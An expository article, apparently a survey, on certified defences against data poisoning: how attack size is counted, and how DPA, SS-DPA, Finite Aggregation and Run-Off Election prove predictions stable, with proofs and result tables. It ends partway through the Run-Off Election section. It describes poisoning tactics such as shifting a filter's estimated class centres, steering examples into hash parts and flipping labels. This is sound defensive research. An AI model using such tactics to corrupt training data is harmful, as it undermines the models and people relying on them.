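# Deterministic and randomised certified defences against adding, removing and replacing training examples

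## What a poisoning certificate promises and how changes are counted

A classifier is a program that gives an input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 for a picture of handwriting. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from training data, which consists of examples that each pair an input with a label. Data poisoning means deliberately changing a model's training data in order to change its predictions. It often takes no special access, because many systems learn from data supplied by users and public websites. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, observed that an attacker can feed false data to such a system simply by creating a user account.

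Attackers differ in what they want. An untargeted attack lowers a model's performance in general, while a targeted one, in the division that *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses, makes the model misclassify specific inputs. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training set so that the bank's model approves one particular application. Targeted attacks are hard to defend against because the defender does not know which input the attacker has in mind and has to guard nearly all of them. (In a backdoor attack the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input, and a proof of safety then has to cover both changes.)

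A certified defence is a method of training and predicting that comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change the prediction for a given input. Most such defences train many models and combine their predictions by vote. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), from 2020, uses each training example to train exactly one model. Bagging is an older technique that trains each model on a random subsample, and a proof for it also appeared in 2020. Later work extends the idea beyond classifiers. For example, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies it to the output of language models.

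Suppose a spam filter has a training set of five emails:

1. "Claim your free cruise" (spam)
2. "Minutes of Tuesday's meeting" (not spam)
3. "Cheap watches, today only" (spam)
4. "Your library book is due" (not spam)
5. "You have won a prize" (spam)

A spammer who sells cruises wants the next advertisement to reach the inbox. The spammer could insert a sixth email, "Photos from our cruise", with the label not spam. They could also remove email 1, replace it with a different email, or keep its text and flip its label to not spam. A label flip is a special case of replacement, since it produces a different example. In practice insertion is the easiest of these changes, because systems collect new data all the time, whereas an attacker who wants to modify old data must first break into the place where it is stored, as Steinhardt and colleagues noted.

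The usual threat model assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the test input, and can write anything into the examples they control. The only limit is on how many examples they change, so what a certificate guarantees depends on how changes are counted.

### Two ways of counting

Write D for the original training set and D′ for the altered one. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure an attack by the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in one set but not in both:

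|D \ D′| + |D′ \ D|

The size of the symmetric difference between two training sets is the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns one into the other. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, and so does flipping a label.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use a different count:

max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|

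Here modifying an example is a single operation, and a replacement costs one. Applied to the five emails, the two formulas give the following.

| Change to the five emails | Size of D′ | Emails in both sets | Symmetric difference | Bagging count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove one | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace one, or flip one label | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Insert two | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
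| Replace one and insert one | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Replace two | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Let a be the number of examples that appear only in D′ and r the number that appear only in D. Then |D′| = |D ∩ D′| + a and |D| = |D ∩ D′| + r, so the bagging count is max(a, r), while the symmetric difference has size a + r.

No single factor converts between the symmetric difference and the bagging count. Inserting two emails and replacing one email both have a symmetric difference of two, but the bagging count is two for the insertions and one for the replacement. In general, the symmetric difference lies between the bagging count and twice the bagging count. A proof that covers every attack up to size R in symmetric difference therefore covers every attack up to R/2, rounded down, in the bagging count. Conversely, a proof up to size r in the bagging count covers at least every attack up to r in symmetric difference,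 along with some larger ones. The two counts are equal only when the attack purely inserts or purely removes examples.

Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, against nine insertions or deletions. This covers only four arbitrary replacements. A bagging result of nine would cover nine replacements, or even nine insertions and nine deletions, which count as eighteen changes under the symmetric difference. Comparing the two nines without converting them makes bagging look weaker than it is.

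The factor of two is independent of machine learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, show it with the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, whose median must stay at or below 5.4. Replacing two of the numbers may break this limit, but if the attacker can only insert or delete numbers, breaking it takes three changes. The limit is therefore safe against one replacement, or against two insertions or deletions.

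Further conventions are in circulation, and each shifts the published figures a little:

- *Run-Off Election* (2023) defines its certificate with a strict inequality, so a value of 10 there covers attacks of size 9.
- Hanneke and colleagues keep the size of the training set fixed, charge one for each replacement and state the budget as a fraction of the data.
- Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define an attacker with budget b who may remove up to b examples and then add up to b, which amounts to the bagging count under another name. All their attackers may also reorder the data for free.
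- For attacks that change labels and nothing else, Levine and Feizi switch to counting flips, at one each.

### From filters to proofs

The natural first defence is a filter that removes suspicious training examples. Researchers have built many such filters and tested them against the attacks known at the time. These tests can show only that particular attacks fail, whereas the defender needs a guarantee that covers every training set the attacker could produce, and there are far too many of those to test. Attackers can also study the filter. Jia and colleagues write that adaptive attacks often break defences supported only by experiments, and Hammoudeh and Lowd add that adapting an attack often takes little effort.

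In an example from Steinhardt and colleagues, a filter computes the centre of each class and discards points that lie too far from it. When the filter used the true centres, no attack they considered pushed the error of a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that already includes the poison. An attacker can therefore add points that shift an estimated centre, which tilts the filter's boundary and lets in poison that the original boundary would have excluded. With the same amount of poison, this attack raised the error from 1% to 40%.

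The same 2017 paper made an early attempt at a guarantee over all attacks. The attacker adds εn poisoned points to n clean ones. The defender discards everything outside a feasible set F and fits a model θ with a convex loss ℓ, in the experiments a linear support vector machine. To bound the worst test loss, the authors first approximate it by the training loss on the clean data. They then add the loss on the poisoned points, which can only raise the total because losses are never negative, and assume that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data. The worst case is then at most

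(1/n) · L(θ; clean data) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in F,

where L is the summed loss, and this holds for any choice of θ. An algorithm searches for a θ that makes the bound small. It alternates between finding the point in F that the current model handles worst and moving the model towards fitting that point. The points it finds along the way form a concrete attack, so the method yields a ceiling on the damage and an example of damage close to it. For the filter with true centres and 30% poison, the certified ceilings on test error were 7% for the digits and 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. The IMDB collection of reviews fared much worse: 3% of poison took the error from 12% to 23%.

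That guarantee covers average accuracy and depends on the two approximations. It also requires the clean data, which a defender does not have in practice, so the paper offers it as a tool for the design stage. The loan applicant's bank has a further problem, because even if the error is capped at 7%, the attacker could still choose exactly which 7% of cases go wrong.

Work from 2020 onwards mostly certifies one prediction at a time and makes no assumption about how the data were generated. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that a guarantee for each input is more informative than an average over inputs. The individual guarantees determine the average but cannot be recovered from it. Inputs also differ a good deal, and there is no reason to expect the same resistance to poisoning for all of them. For example, a handwritten 1 is usually easier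 to recognise than an 8 or a 9.

### Reading a certificate

Suppose a learning procedure trained on a set D predicts c for a test input x. A certificate is a proof that the same procedure would also predict c for x if trained on any set within a stated distance of D. The certified radius, which Jia and colleagues call the "certified poisoning size", is the largest attack the certificate covers, measured by the method's own way of counting changes. The radius is only a lower bound on the attack size needed to change the prediction. An attack one step larger might succeed, or the prediction might withstand much larger attacks.

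A voting defence derives its certified radius from the vote margin, which is the gap in votes between the winning class and the runner-up. Each voting model is called a base classifier. With nine base classifiers, a new email might get seven votes for spam and two for not spam, a margin of five. If each insertion or removal can affect only one base classifier, it can flip at most one vote and narrow the margin by at most two. After two changes the vote is at worst five to four, so the email is still classified as spam, but a third change could reverse the result. The certified radius is therefore two, measured in symmetric difference.

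The set D in the definition is whatever training set the defender has, and it may already be poisoned. The certificate is still useful in that case because both counts are the same in either direction, as Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) note explicitly for the symmetric difference in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. If the clean set lies within the certified radius of the poisoned one, it would have produced the same prediction. An attack of size b that changed a prediction must therefore leave that prediction with a radius below b, so a small attack cannot cause a wrong prediction with a large certificate. This argument needs a method whose certificates hold for every possible training set, which Gao and colleagues make a separate requirement called "universal". The defender must also judge how many examples an attacker could plausibly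 have changed, since the certificate contains no information about that.

A certificate also does not establish that the prediction is correct. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". Poisoning cannot change its output, so it earns a certificate of unlimited size on every input, including those where the true answer is positive. They propose a stronger guarantee, that the prediction is correct, which requires assuming that the true rule belongs to a known class. Without some such assumption, the stability of the prediction is about as much as one can prove, and *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) observes that most theoretical work has concentrated on stability.

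Experiments bring correctness back in through the test set, where the true labels are known. Certified accuracy at size r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certified radius of at least r. Clean accuracy is ordinary test accuracy when nobody has poisoned anything. Take four test emails, three of them classified correctly with radii 0, 1 and 3, and one classified wrongly with radius 5. Clean accuracy is 75%. Certified accuracy is 50% at size 1 and 25% at sizes 2 and 3, and the wrong answer never counts, however stable it is. (The Finite Aggregation paper by Wang and colleagues uses "certified fraction" for the same quantity.)

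Certified accuracy is a conservative measure. As Levine and Feizi explain, it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget to choose a different poisoned training set for each test input. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned set for all test inputs, and so may cause fewer errors than certified accuracy implies.

Certificates also differ in whether they carry a probability of error. A deterministic certificate has none. DPA achieves this with a fixed, finite list of base classifiers and a training procedure that always produces the same model from the same data, so the defender can count every vote. Bagging in its ideal form takes a vote over all possible random subsamples. Jia and colleagues draw 30 examples at a time from the 60,000 in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, which allows 60,000³⁰ different draws, too many to train a model on each. They train 1,000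 models and use the observed votes to put statistical limits on the true vote shares. The resulting certificate is probabilistic, and all the radii they report for the 10,000 test images are valid together with probability at least 99.9%. There is at most a 0.1% chance that an unlucky draw of subsamples made at least one of those radii too large. This differs from the chance that a given attack succeeds, because no attack within a valid radius can change the prediction of the ideal vote.

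## Voting over disjoint parts of the data

Levine and Feizi presented Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. DPA uses each training example to train only one model. Its deterministic certificate holds for any data and any kind of base classifier, as long as training on the same data always produces the same model.

### The procedure

The defender chooses a learning algorithm, a number of parts k and a hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a training example into a whole number. The rest takes four steps:

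1. Compute each example's hash and divide it by k. The remainder is the number of the part to which the example belongs.
2. Train one base classifier on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
3. Run all k base classifiers on the test input and count the votes, writing n_c for the number of votes for class c.
4. Return the class with the most votes. The classes have a fixed numbering, and in a tie the lowest number wins.

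For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With 50 parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 20,013 goes into part 13, because dividing 20,013 by 50 leaves a remainder of 13.

### The certified radius and its proof

If the vote returns class c, the certified radius in symmetric difference is

r = ⌊ (n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2 ⌋,

where the maximum runs over all other classes c′ and the outer brackets mean rounding down. The term 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival class has a lower number than c, and 0 otherwise. It gives such a rival one extra vote, because that rival would win a tie.

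To prove this, suppose an attacker turns the training set D into D′ with at most r insertions and removals. An example in both sets has the same hash in both, so it stays in the same part. A part can therefore change only if one of the inserted or removed examples belongs to it. Each of those examples belongs to exactly one part, so at most r parts change. Every other part contains the same examples as before and therefore produces the same model and the same vote.

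So at most r votes can change. In the worst case, all of them move from c to a single rival c′, which narrows the gap by 2r. Class c still wins if the remaining gap is at least 0, or at least 1 when c′ has the lower class number. Class c is therefore safe if n_c − n_c′ − 1[c′ < c] is at least 2r for every rival c′, and the formula gives the largest whole number r that satisfies this.

In an ensemble of 50 base classifiers that recognise handwritten digits, 33 vote for 3 on one test image, 13 vote for 8, and four vote for other digits. Ties go to the lower class number, which here is the digit itself. Ten changes could bring the vote to 23 against 23, but 3 would still win the tie, so the radius is (33 − 13)/2 = 10. If the vote counts for 3 and 8 were swapped, 8 would lose a tie, so the radius would be (33 − 14)/2 = 9.5, rounded down to 9. A replacement counts as two changes, so the prediction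 is safe against five replacements in the first case and four in the second.

The formula uses only the vote counts. The defender cannot tell from these whether changing a base classifier's vote would take one poisoned example or fifty, so the proof assumes that one is always enough.

### What the hash may depend on

The proof needs each example to stay in its part however the rest of the training set changes, so the hash may use only the example itself. Suppose the defender of the five-email spam filter sorted the emails alphabetically and dealt them out to the parts in turn. A spammer could insert one email that comes first alphabetically, which would move every other email to the next part and alter every model. Dealing emails out in order of arrival has the same weakness, and so does any rule that assigns emails to whichever part is smallest.

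Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, state the condition more generally. The part an item is assigned to may depend on the item and on any data the defender knows to be clean. The items need not be statistically independent, so the same proof works for the links in a network.

The hash does not have to be secret. With the pixel-sum rule, anyone can steer an image into a chosen part by making a few pixels slightly brighter. An attacker who knows the rule does the most damage by putting each poisoned example into a different part whose model currently votes for the winner, and the proof already assumes this attack. Putting several poisoned examples into the same part weakens the attack, because together they can change only one vote.

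A poor hash can still hurt accuracy by splitting the data so unevenly that some models have too few examples to learn from. Levine and Feizi therefore recommend a function whose values spread roughly evenly over the k parts, and Gosch and colleagues use MD5, a standard hash function. The certificate does not rely on MD5 being secure, so MD5's known security weaknesses do not affect it.

### Making training repeatable

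Training on an untouched part must also produce exactly the same model each time. Ordinary neural network training does not, because it sets the initial weights and crops the training images at random, and its result depends on the order in which the examples arrive.

Levine and Feizi remove both sources of variation. Before training, they sort the examples in each part by pixel values, with the label added at the end as one more value. They also fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its later "random" numbers. The model then depends only on which examples are in the part. (Keeping training repeatable across machines and software versions is a practical burden in its own right.)

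The code Levine and Feizi started from rescaled images using constants computed from the full training set, even when it trained a model on a small subset. Inserting one image would have slightly changed the input to every model, and the proof would have failed. They therefore compute the constants separately for each part.

The proof holds whether the parts share a seed or each has its own. Levine and Feizi use each part's number as its seed because this makes the vote more accurate. With 1,200 parts on the MNIST digits, clean accuracy was 95.85% with different seeds and 95.33% with a shared one. Models with the same seed tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct. Levine and Feizi suspect that cropping every small training set in the same pattern introduces a shared bias.

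### Published results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (60,000 training images), CIFAR-10 (50,000) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB; 39,209 training images of 43 kinds of sign). The base classifiers were convolutional neural networks with the Network-in-Network design. In the following table, base accuracy is the average accuracy of a single base classifier, and the median radius is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%.

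| Data set | Parts (k) | Images per model | Base accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
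| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

MNIST is the best case for the method. With 3,000 parts, each model trains on 20 images, about two of each digit, and is wrong half the time. The vote is still right for 93% of test images because the wrong votes are split among the nine other digits. At least half of the test images are certified against about 500 insertions or removals, or 0.8% of the training set.

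The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker. To protect against nine changes, less than 0.02% of the training set, the defender has to accept a clean accuracy of 70%. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary far more than digits do, and a model needs many more of them to be useful.

Training all k models takes less computing time than their number suggests, because each example is used to train only one model, so the total amount of training data is about the same as for a single model. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, each model took 1.49 minutes to train on one graphics processor, or about 75 minutes for all 50. The 1,200 MNIST models took 0.33 minutes each, or between six and seven hours in total, and much of that time was a fixed overhead for starting each model. A defender with several processors can train the models in parallel.

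### Choosing the number of parts

The margin is at most k, when all k base classifiers agree, so the radius cannot exceed k/2. With 50 parts, no prediction can be certified against more than 25 changes. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each classifier with less data, so the classifiers disagree more and the margin becomes a smaller share of the votes.

In their Finite Aggregation paper, Wang and colleagues ran DPA again with the same settings and reported certified accuracy at several attack sizes. For CIFAR-10 their figures are:

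| Insertions or removals | 50 parts | 250 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 70.15% | 55.84% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |
| 30 | 0% (above the ceiling) | 25.81% |
| 50 | 0% (above the ceiling) | 13.55% |

Splitting the data into 50 parts gives a larger median radius than splitting it into 250, but 250 is the better choice for a defender worried about 20 poisoned images. For one who expects only a handful, 50 is better. On the traffic signs, more parts start to help only at a much higher number of changes. At 15 changes, 50 parts certify 64.14% of the test images and 100 parts only 30.19%. Using 100 parts is better only near the largest number of changes that 50 parts can certify against. At 24 changes, 50 parts certify 14.27%, while 100 parts still certify 17.16% at 25.

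The best choice of k depends on how little data a model can manage with. Let N be the size of the training set and n = N/k the average size of a part. If a share p₁ of the base classifiers votes for the winner and a share p₂ for the runner-up, the radius is roughly

k (p₁ − p₂)/2 = N (p₁ − p₂)/(2n).

For a given gap between the shares, halving the data that each model needs doubles the radius. Wang and colleagues tested this in their paper on the lethal dose conjecture by changing how the base classifiers were trained, but not the voting scheme. They used AutoAugment, a ready-made set of image distortions that produces extra variety from few examples. The new base classifiers matched the accuracy of the old ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on the GTSRB traffic signs. They raised k accordingly, and at similar certified accuracy, DPA then tolerated about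 twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. The distortions may not account for the whole gain, since the new models also trained for at least three times as many passes over the data, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate.

The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples, where n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs. If it is true, DPA with such a learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. This is perhaps the strongest argument for DPA, since most further progress would then have to come from better learners rather than cleverer voting.

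DPA suits large training sets because each model trains on only one part of the data. Gosch and colleagues used a small training set from Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven classes, and split up the known labels to certify against label flips. With 281 parts, each model has four labels on average, fewer than there are classes. Even with 80 parts, clean accuracy is only about 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on all the labels.

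### Label flips and the value of trusted inputs

Sometimes a defender has reason to trust the inputs but not the labels. For example, a company might take its own photographs and pay outside workers to label them. Levine and Feizi designed a variant for this case, Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), which differs from DPA in two ways.

In SS-DPA, each base classifier can learn from all the training images but receives only the labels in its own part. SS-DPA can therefore use existing methods for semi-supervised learning, which is learning from many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones.

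The second difference is how the parts are formed. The defender sorts all the images by pixel values and deals them out in turn, so that the parts are as equal in size as possible. This is safe here because an attacker who can only flip labels cannot change the order of the images, but it would be unsafe in general, as the alphabetical spam filter showed. The equal sizes help a little. With 3,000 parts on MNIST, the median radius was 645 flips with sorting and 606 with hashing. On the other two data sets the difference was at most five flips.

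A label flip changes exactly one part, so the rest of the proof and the formula are the same as for DPA, with the radius measured in label flips.

Training k models on the whole set of images could take a lot of computation. Many semi-supervised methods mix labelled and unlabelled images throughout training, so they would have to repeat all of it for every part. Levine and Feizi instead do the unlabelled learning once. For MNIST they use RotNet, which trains a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they use SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar outputs for two distorted versions of the same image. Neither task requires labels, and both produce features, which are numerical descriptions that capture much of an image's content. The base classifiers share these features, and for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB each one is only a linear classifier that takes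 them as input.

| Data set | Parts (k) | Base accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median radius (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 |
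| GTSRB | 200 | 91.54% | 96.34% | 99 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

(These medians may be one too high. With 50 parts, the formula allows a radius of 25 only when the winner is the first class, which accounts for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. For all other classes the limit is 24, so the median cannot be 25. If the DPA table has the same flaw, its nine changes for CIFAR-10 are really eight.)

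On CIFAR-10 the best median rises from nine general changes to 392 label flips. Almost all of this gain comes from the SimCLR features. With 1,000 parts, each model has 50 labelled images, about five per class. A network trained from scratch on them is right 23% of the time, while a linear classifier with SimCLR features is right 76% of the time, because the features already capture the patterns that are hard to learn from so few images. The defender can therefore go from 50 parts to 1,000 and lose less than two percentage points of clean accuracy, while the upper limit on the radius rises from 25 to 500. Counting label flips instead of general changes explains little of the gain. DPA's pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so a flip affects only one part there too, and the median of nine also covers nine flips.

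On MNIST, where 50 images were already nearly enough, trusted inputs help much less, raising the median only from 448 to 485 with 1,200 parts. Both results are well above those of the earlier label-flip defence by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which adds random noise to the labels and reached a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

Levine and Feizi take the idea to its limit in an experiment on telling 1s from 7s, where each of the 13,007 training images is its own part. A clustering algorithm first divides the unlabelled images into two groups. Each "model" has only one labelled image, and it votes for that image's label if the test image is in the same group, and for the other label if not. The labels therefore only determine which group is the 1s and which is the 7s. Clean accuracy is 95.5%, and every correct prediction is safe against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of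 all labels. No voting scheme of this kind could tolerate many more flips, since flipping half of the labels would make the two groups indistinguishable.

All these figures assume that the attacker cannot add, remove or change images. If the attacker can insert even one, the sorted order shifts and the shared features may change for every base classifier at once, so the certificate no longer applies. Attacks on this kind of feature learning exist. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) lists PatchSearch among current defences, a filter that looks for training images carrying a patch intended to corrupt a self-supervised model. A defender who collects images from the open web therefore has little basis for trusting them as SS-DPA requires, even if careful employees supply the labels. The certificate is most useful when the images come from the defender's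 own cameras or archives.

### How fragile are the base classifiers?

DPA and SS-DPA assume that one poisoned example could change any base classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop this assumption for label flips. They use the internals of each base classifier to compute how many flips in its part of the data it would take to change its vote to each of the other classes. An algorithm then finds the smallest number of flips that changes the overall result.

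The new method uses idealised neural networks of infinite width as base classifiers, because their behaviour can be described exactly with mathematics. On CIFAR-10, with strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model from following individual labels too closely), it certified a median radius of 219 label flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. Vote counts alone could never certify more than five flips with 10 parts. The new method adds little with 1,000 parts, because each model has only 50 labels and a single flip often can change its vote.

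The 392 flips of SS-DPA are still higher than this result, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a more generous measure, the median over correctly classified images only. The two figures also come from different base classifiers. With weak regularisation, more parts helped in their experiments as well. The comparison does show that a vote among a few robust models can withstand far more poisoning than can be proved from its vote counts, so the ceiling of k/2 is a limit of the proof and not of the ensemble.

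## Getting larger certificates from the same amount of data per model

DPA's certificate assumes that every inserted or removed example takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. It also ignores any model that votes for neither of these two classes. In the ensemble of 50 digit classifiers from the previous section, the four models that voted for digits other than 3 and 8 added nothing to the radius, even if they all rated 3 far above 8. Finite Aggregation (2022) improves on the assumption about votes, and Run-Off Election (2023) uses the ignored models. Both methods are deterministic and give each model as much data as DPA would.

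### Finite Aggregation

In DPA each part of the data trains one model, so an attacker can aim every poisoned example at a model that votes for the winner. Wang and colleagues make this harder by using each part to train several models, whose votes may differ. Their method has two settings: k, which fixes the amount of data per model as in DPA, and d, the number of models that use each example. The defender proceeds as follows:

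1. Split the training set into kd parts with a hash of each example's content.
2. Copy each part into d of kd new training sets, so that every set receives exactly d parts.
3. Train one model on each set and take a vote among all kd models.

Each model is trained on d of the kd parts, or 1/k of the data, as in DPA with k parts. With d = 1 the method is DPA. For the second step, Wang and colleagues draw d offsets once, with a fixed random seed, and send part j to the models numbered j plus each offset, wrapping around after the last model. This assignment does not depend on the training data, so a poisoned example cannot change which models are trained on the other examples.

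Write v(c) for the share of all kd votes that go to class c, and v(c | j) for the share among the d models that use part j. If c wins the vote, then poisoning part j in favour of a rival c′ carries the charge

q(j) = 1 + v(c | j) − v(c′ | j).

The prediction is safe against m insertions or removals if, for every rival c′,

(1/k) · (sum of the m largest charges) ≤ v(c) − v(c′) − 1[c′ < c]/(kd).

An inserted or removed example belongs to one part, so it can affect only the d models trained on that part. In the worst case, all of them switch to c′. This narrows the gap by two votes for each model that had voted for c, by one for each that had voted for a third class, and by none for each that had already voted for c′. The average over the d models is q(j), and these models make up 1/k of the ensemble, which explains the factor in front. For several poisoned examples, the bound adds up the contributions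 of their parts. It may count a model twice if that model was trained on two of those parts, so the certificate remains valid but can be smaller than necessary.

DPA's bound amounts to counting every change as 2. The new bound counts each change as at most 2, and as exactly 2 only when all d models vote for the winner. For any fixed set of trained models, the new certificate is therefore at least as large as one that counts every change as 2.

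Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with pictures of animals. The classes are dog, cat, deer and bird, in that order, so dog wins a tie against cat. In a DPA ensemble of six models, three vote for cat and one votes for each of the other animals. One poisoned example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote. Dog then wins the 2–2 tie, so the radius is 0.

With Finite Aggregation and d = 2 there are twelve models. Suppose they vote in the same proportions, six for cat and two for each other animal, and that each part feeds two neighbouring models, exactly one of which votes for cat. An attacker who wants dog to win does the most damage by changing a part whose other model votes for deer or bird. The charge for that part is 1 + 1/2 − 0 = 1.5. For one change, the left side of the condition is 1.5/6 = 1/4 and the right side is 6/12 − 2/12 − 1/12 = 1/4, so the condition holds. It also holds for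 deer and bird, so the radius is 1. At worst, one change leaves five votes for cat and four for dog.

In the experiments, the largest gains over DPA with the same k all came with d = 32:

| Data set | k | Insertions or removals | Certified accuracy, DPA | Certified accuracy, Finite Aggregation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 3.87 |
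| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 4.77 |

Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of DPA's in all three cases. The improvement for single images is modest on CIFAR-10, where the finer charges, with k = 50 and d = 32, enlarged the radius for 38% of test images, by 1.18 changes on average. On MNIST, they enlarged the radius for 58% of images, by about 18 changes.

The method helps only if the attacker cannot find enough parts whose models all vote for the winner. Suppose the winner has 90% of the votes and the votes are spread at random over the models. With d = 32, the chance that all 32 models of a given part vote for the winner is 0.9³², or about 3.4%. About 55 of 1,600 parts would then be unanimous, so an attacker with 20 changes can make all of them in parts that carry the full charge of 2. If the winner has only 60% of the votes, the chance is below one in ten million. This fits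 the results on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, where the gain shrinks from 3.87 points at 10 changes to 0.57 points at 20, because only images with near-unanimous votes can be certified against 20 changes. Unanimous parts are also easy to find when d is small. With k = 250 and d = 3, only 0.33% of the CIFAR-10 images got a larger radius.

A larger d also makes ties rarer, because the tie term in the condition is one vote out of kd instead of one out of k. Wang and colleagues credit this effect for an extra gain in certified accuracy near the largest number of changes DPA can certify. On GTSRB with k = 50, certified accuracy at 24 changes rose from 14.27% to 17.61%.

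Finite Aggregation requires d times as much training as DPA. For CIFAR-10 with k = 250, DPA took about 3 hours on one graphics processor and Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours, according to measurements in *Run-Off Election*. Prediction is also slower because every input must pass through all kd models, which number 38,400 on MNIST with d = 32. The extra models do not always increase the number of certified images, because they are not the same models that DPA would have trained. At 500 changes on MNIST, Finite Aggregation with d = 32 certified 31.09% of the test images, slightly fewer than DPA's 32.42%.

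### Run-Off Election

Keivan Rezaei and three colleagues left the training alone and changed how the defender counts the votes. A neural network computes a score for every class and normally votes for the class with the highest score. Run-Off Election also uses the other scores, in two rounds:

1. Each model votes for its highest-scoring class, and the two classes with the most votes go through.
2. Every model votes for whichever of these two classes it scores higher, and the class with more votes wins.

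In both rounds, ties go to the class with the lower number. Models that voted for an eliminated class now also help decide the result. Their scores for the two finalists may not be very reliable, since they scored another class highest, but choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among ten.

The attacker can now succeed in more ways. They can change enough models for the runner-up to win the second round, or eliminate the winner in the first round by lifting two other classes above it. They can also help a third class overtake the runner-up in the first round and then beat the winner in the second, which may require taking votes away from the runner-up.

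To cover all of these, Rezaei and colleagues start with the gap between two classes, n_c − n_c′ + 1[c′ > c], where n_c is the number of votes for c. Class c stays ahead of c′ while the gap is positive. With DPA's disjoint parts, one change reduces the gap by at most two, so an attacker needs at least half as many changes as the gap, rounded up, to put c′ ahead.

For the first round, let i and j be the winner's gaps to two challengers. Turning one of the winner's votes into a vote for the first challenger reduces i by two and j by one, and the reverse holds for the second challenger. The smallest number of changes that puts both challengers ahead is therefore

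T(i, j) = 1 + min(T(i − 2, j − 1), T(i − 1, j − 2))

when both gaps are at least 2. Otherwise it is half of the larger gap, rounded up. The defender computes this for every pair of challengers and keeps the smallest result, A.

To win the second round, a challenger has to pass the runner-up in round one and beat the winner in round two. (If the challenger is the runner-up, the first step needs no changes.) One poisoned example may help with both steps, so adding the numbers of changes they need could overstate what the attacker needs. The defender instead takes the larger of the two numbers for each challenger, and B is the smallest of these values over all challengers. Any successful attack needs at least min(A, B) changes, so the certified radius is min(A, B) − 1.

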